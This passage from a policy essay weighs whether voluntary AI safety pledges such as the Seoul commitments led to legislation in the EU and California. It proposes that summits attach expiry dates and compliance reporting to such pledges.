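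Yoshua Bengio took the opposite view in 2024, telling Computer Weekly that the Seoul pledge was an important step but that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Developments in the EU and California partly support his view, because both made the safety framework a legal document within about 16 months of Seoul. They might have done so without the pledge, since European legislators had agreed the AI Act before the summit and California was already debating SB 1047, which would have required safety plans. The pledge probably helped most with the content of the rules, because officials could study a dozen existing frameworks before deciding what to require.

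On this evidence, pledges help legislators who already want to act, but they also let other governments put off legislating. A summit could make that harder by giving each pledge an expiry date. After, say, 18 months, the governments that announced the pledge would have to publish how many companies had complied and state, with reasons, whether they now intended to legislate. The White House pledges came close to this because companies meant to keep them until regulation took over, but they set no date, and Congress has not passed a law to replace them.
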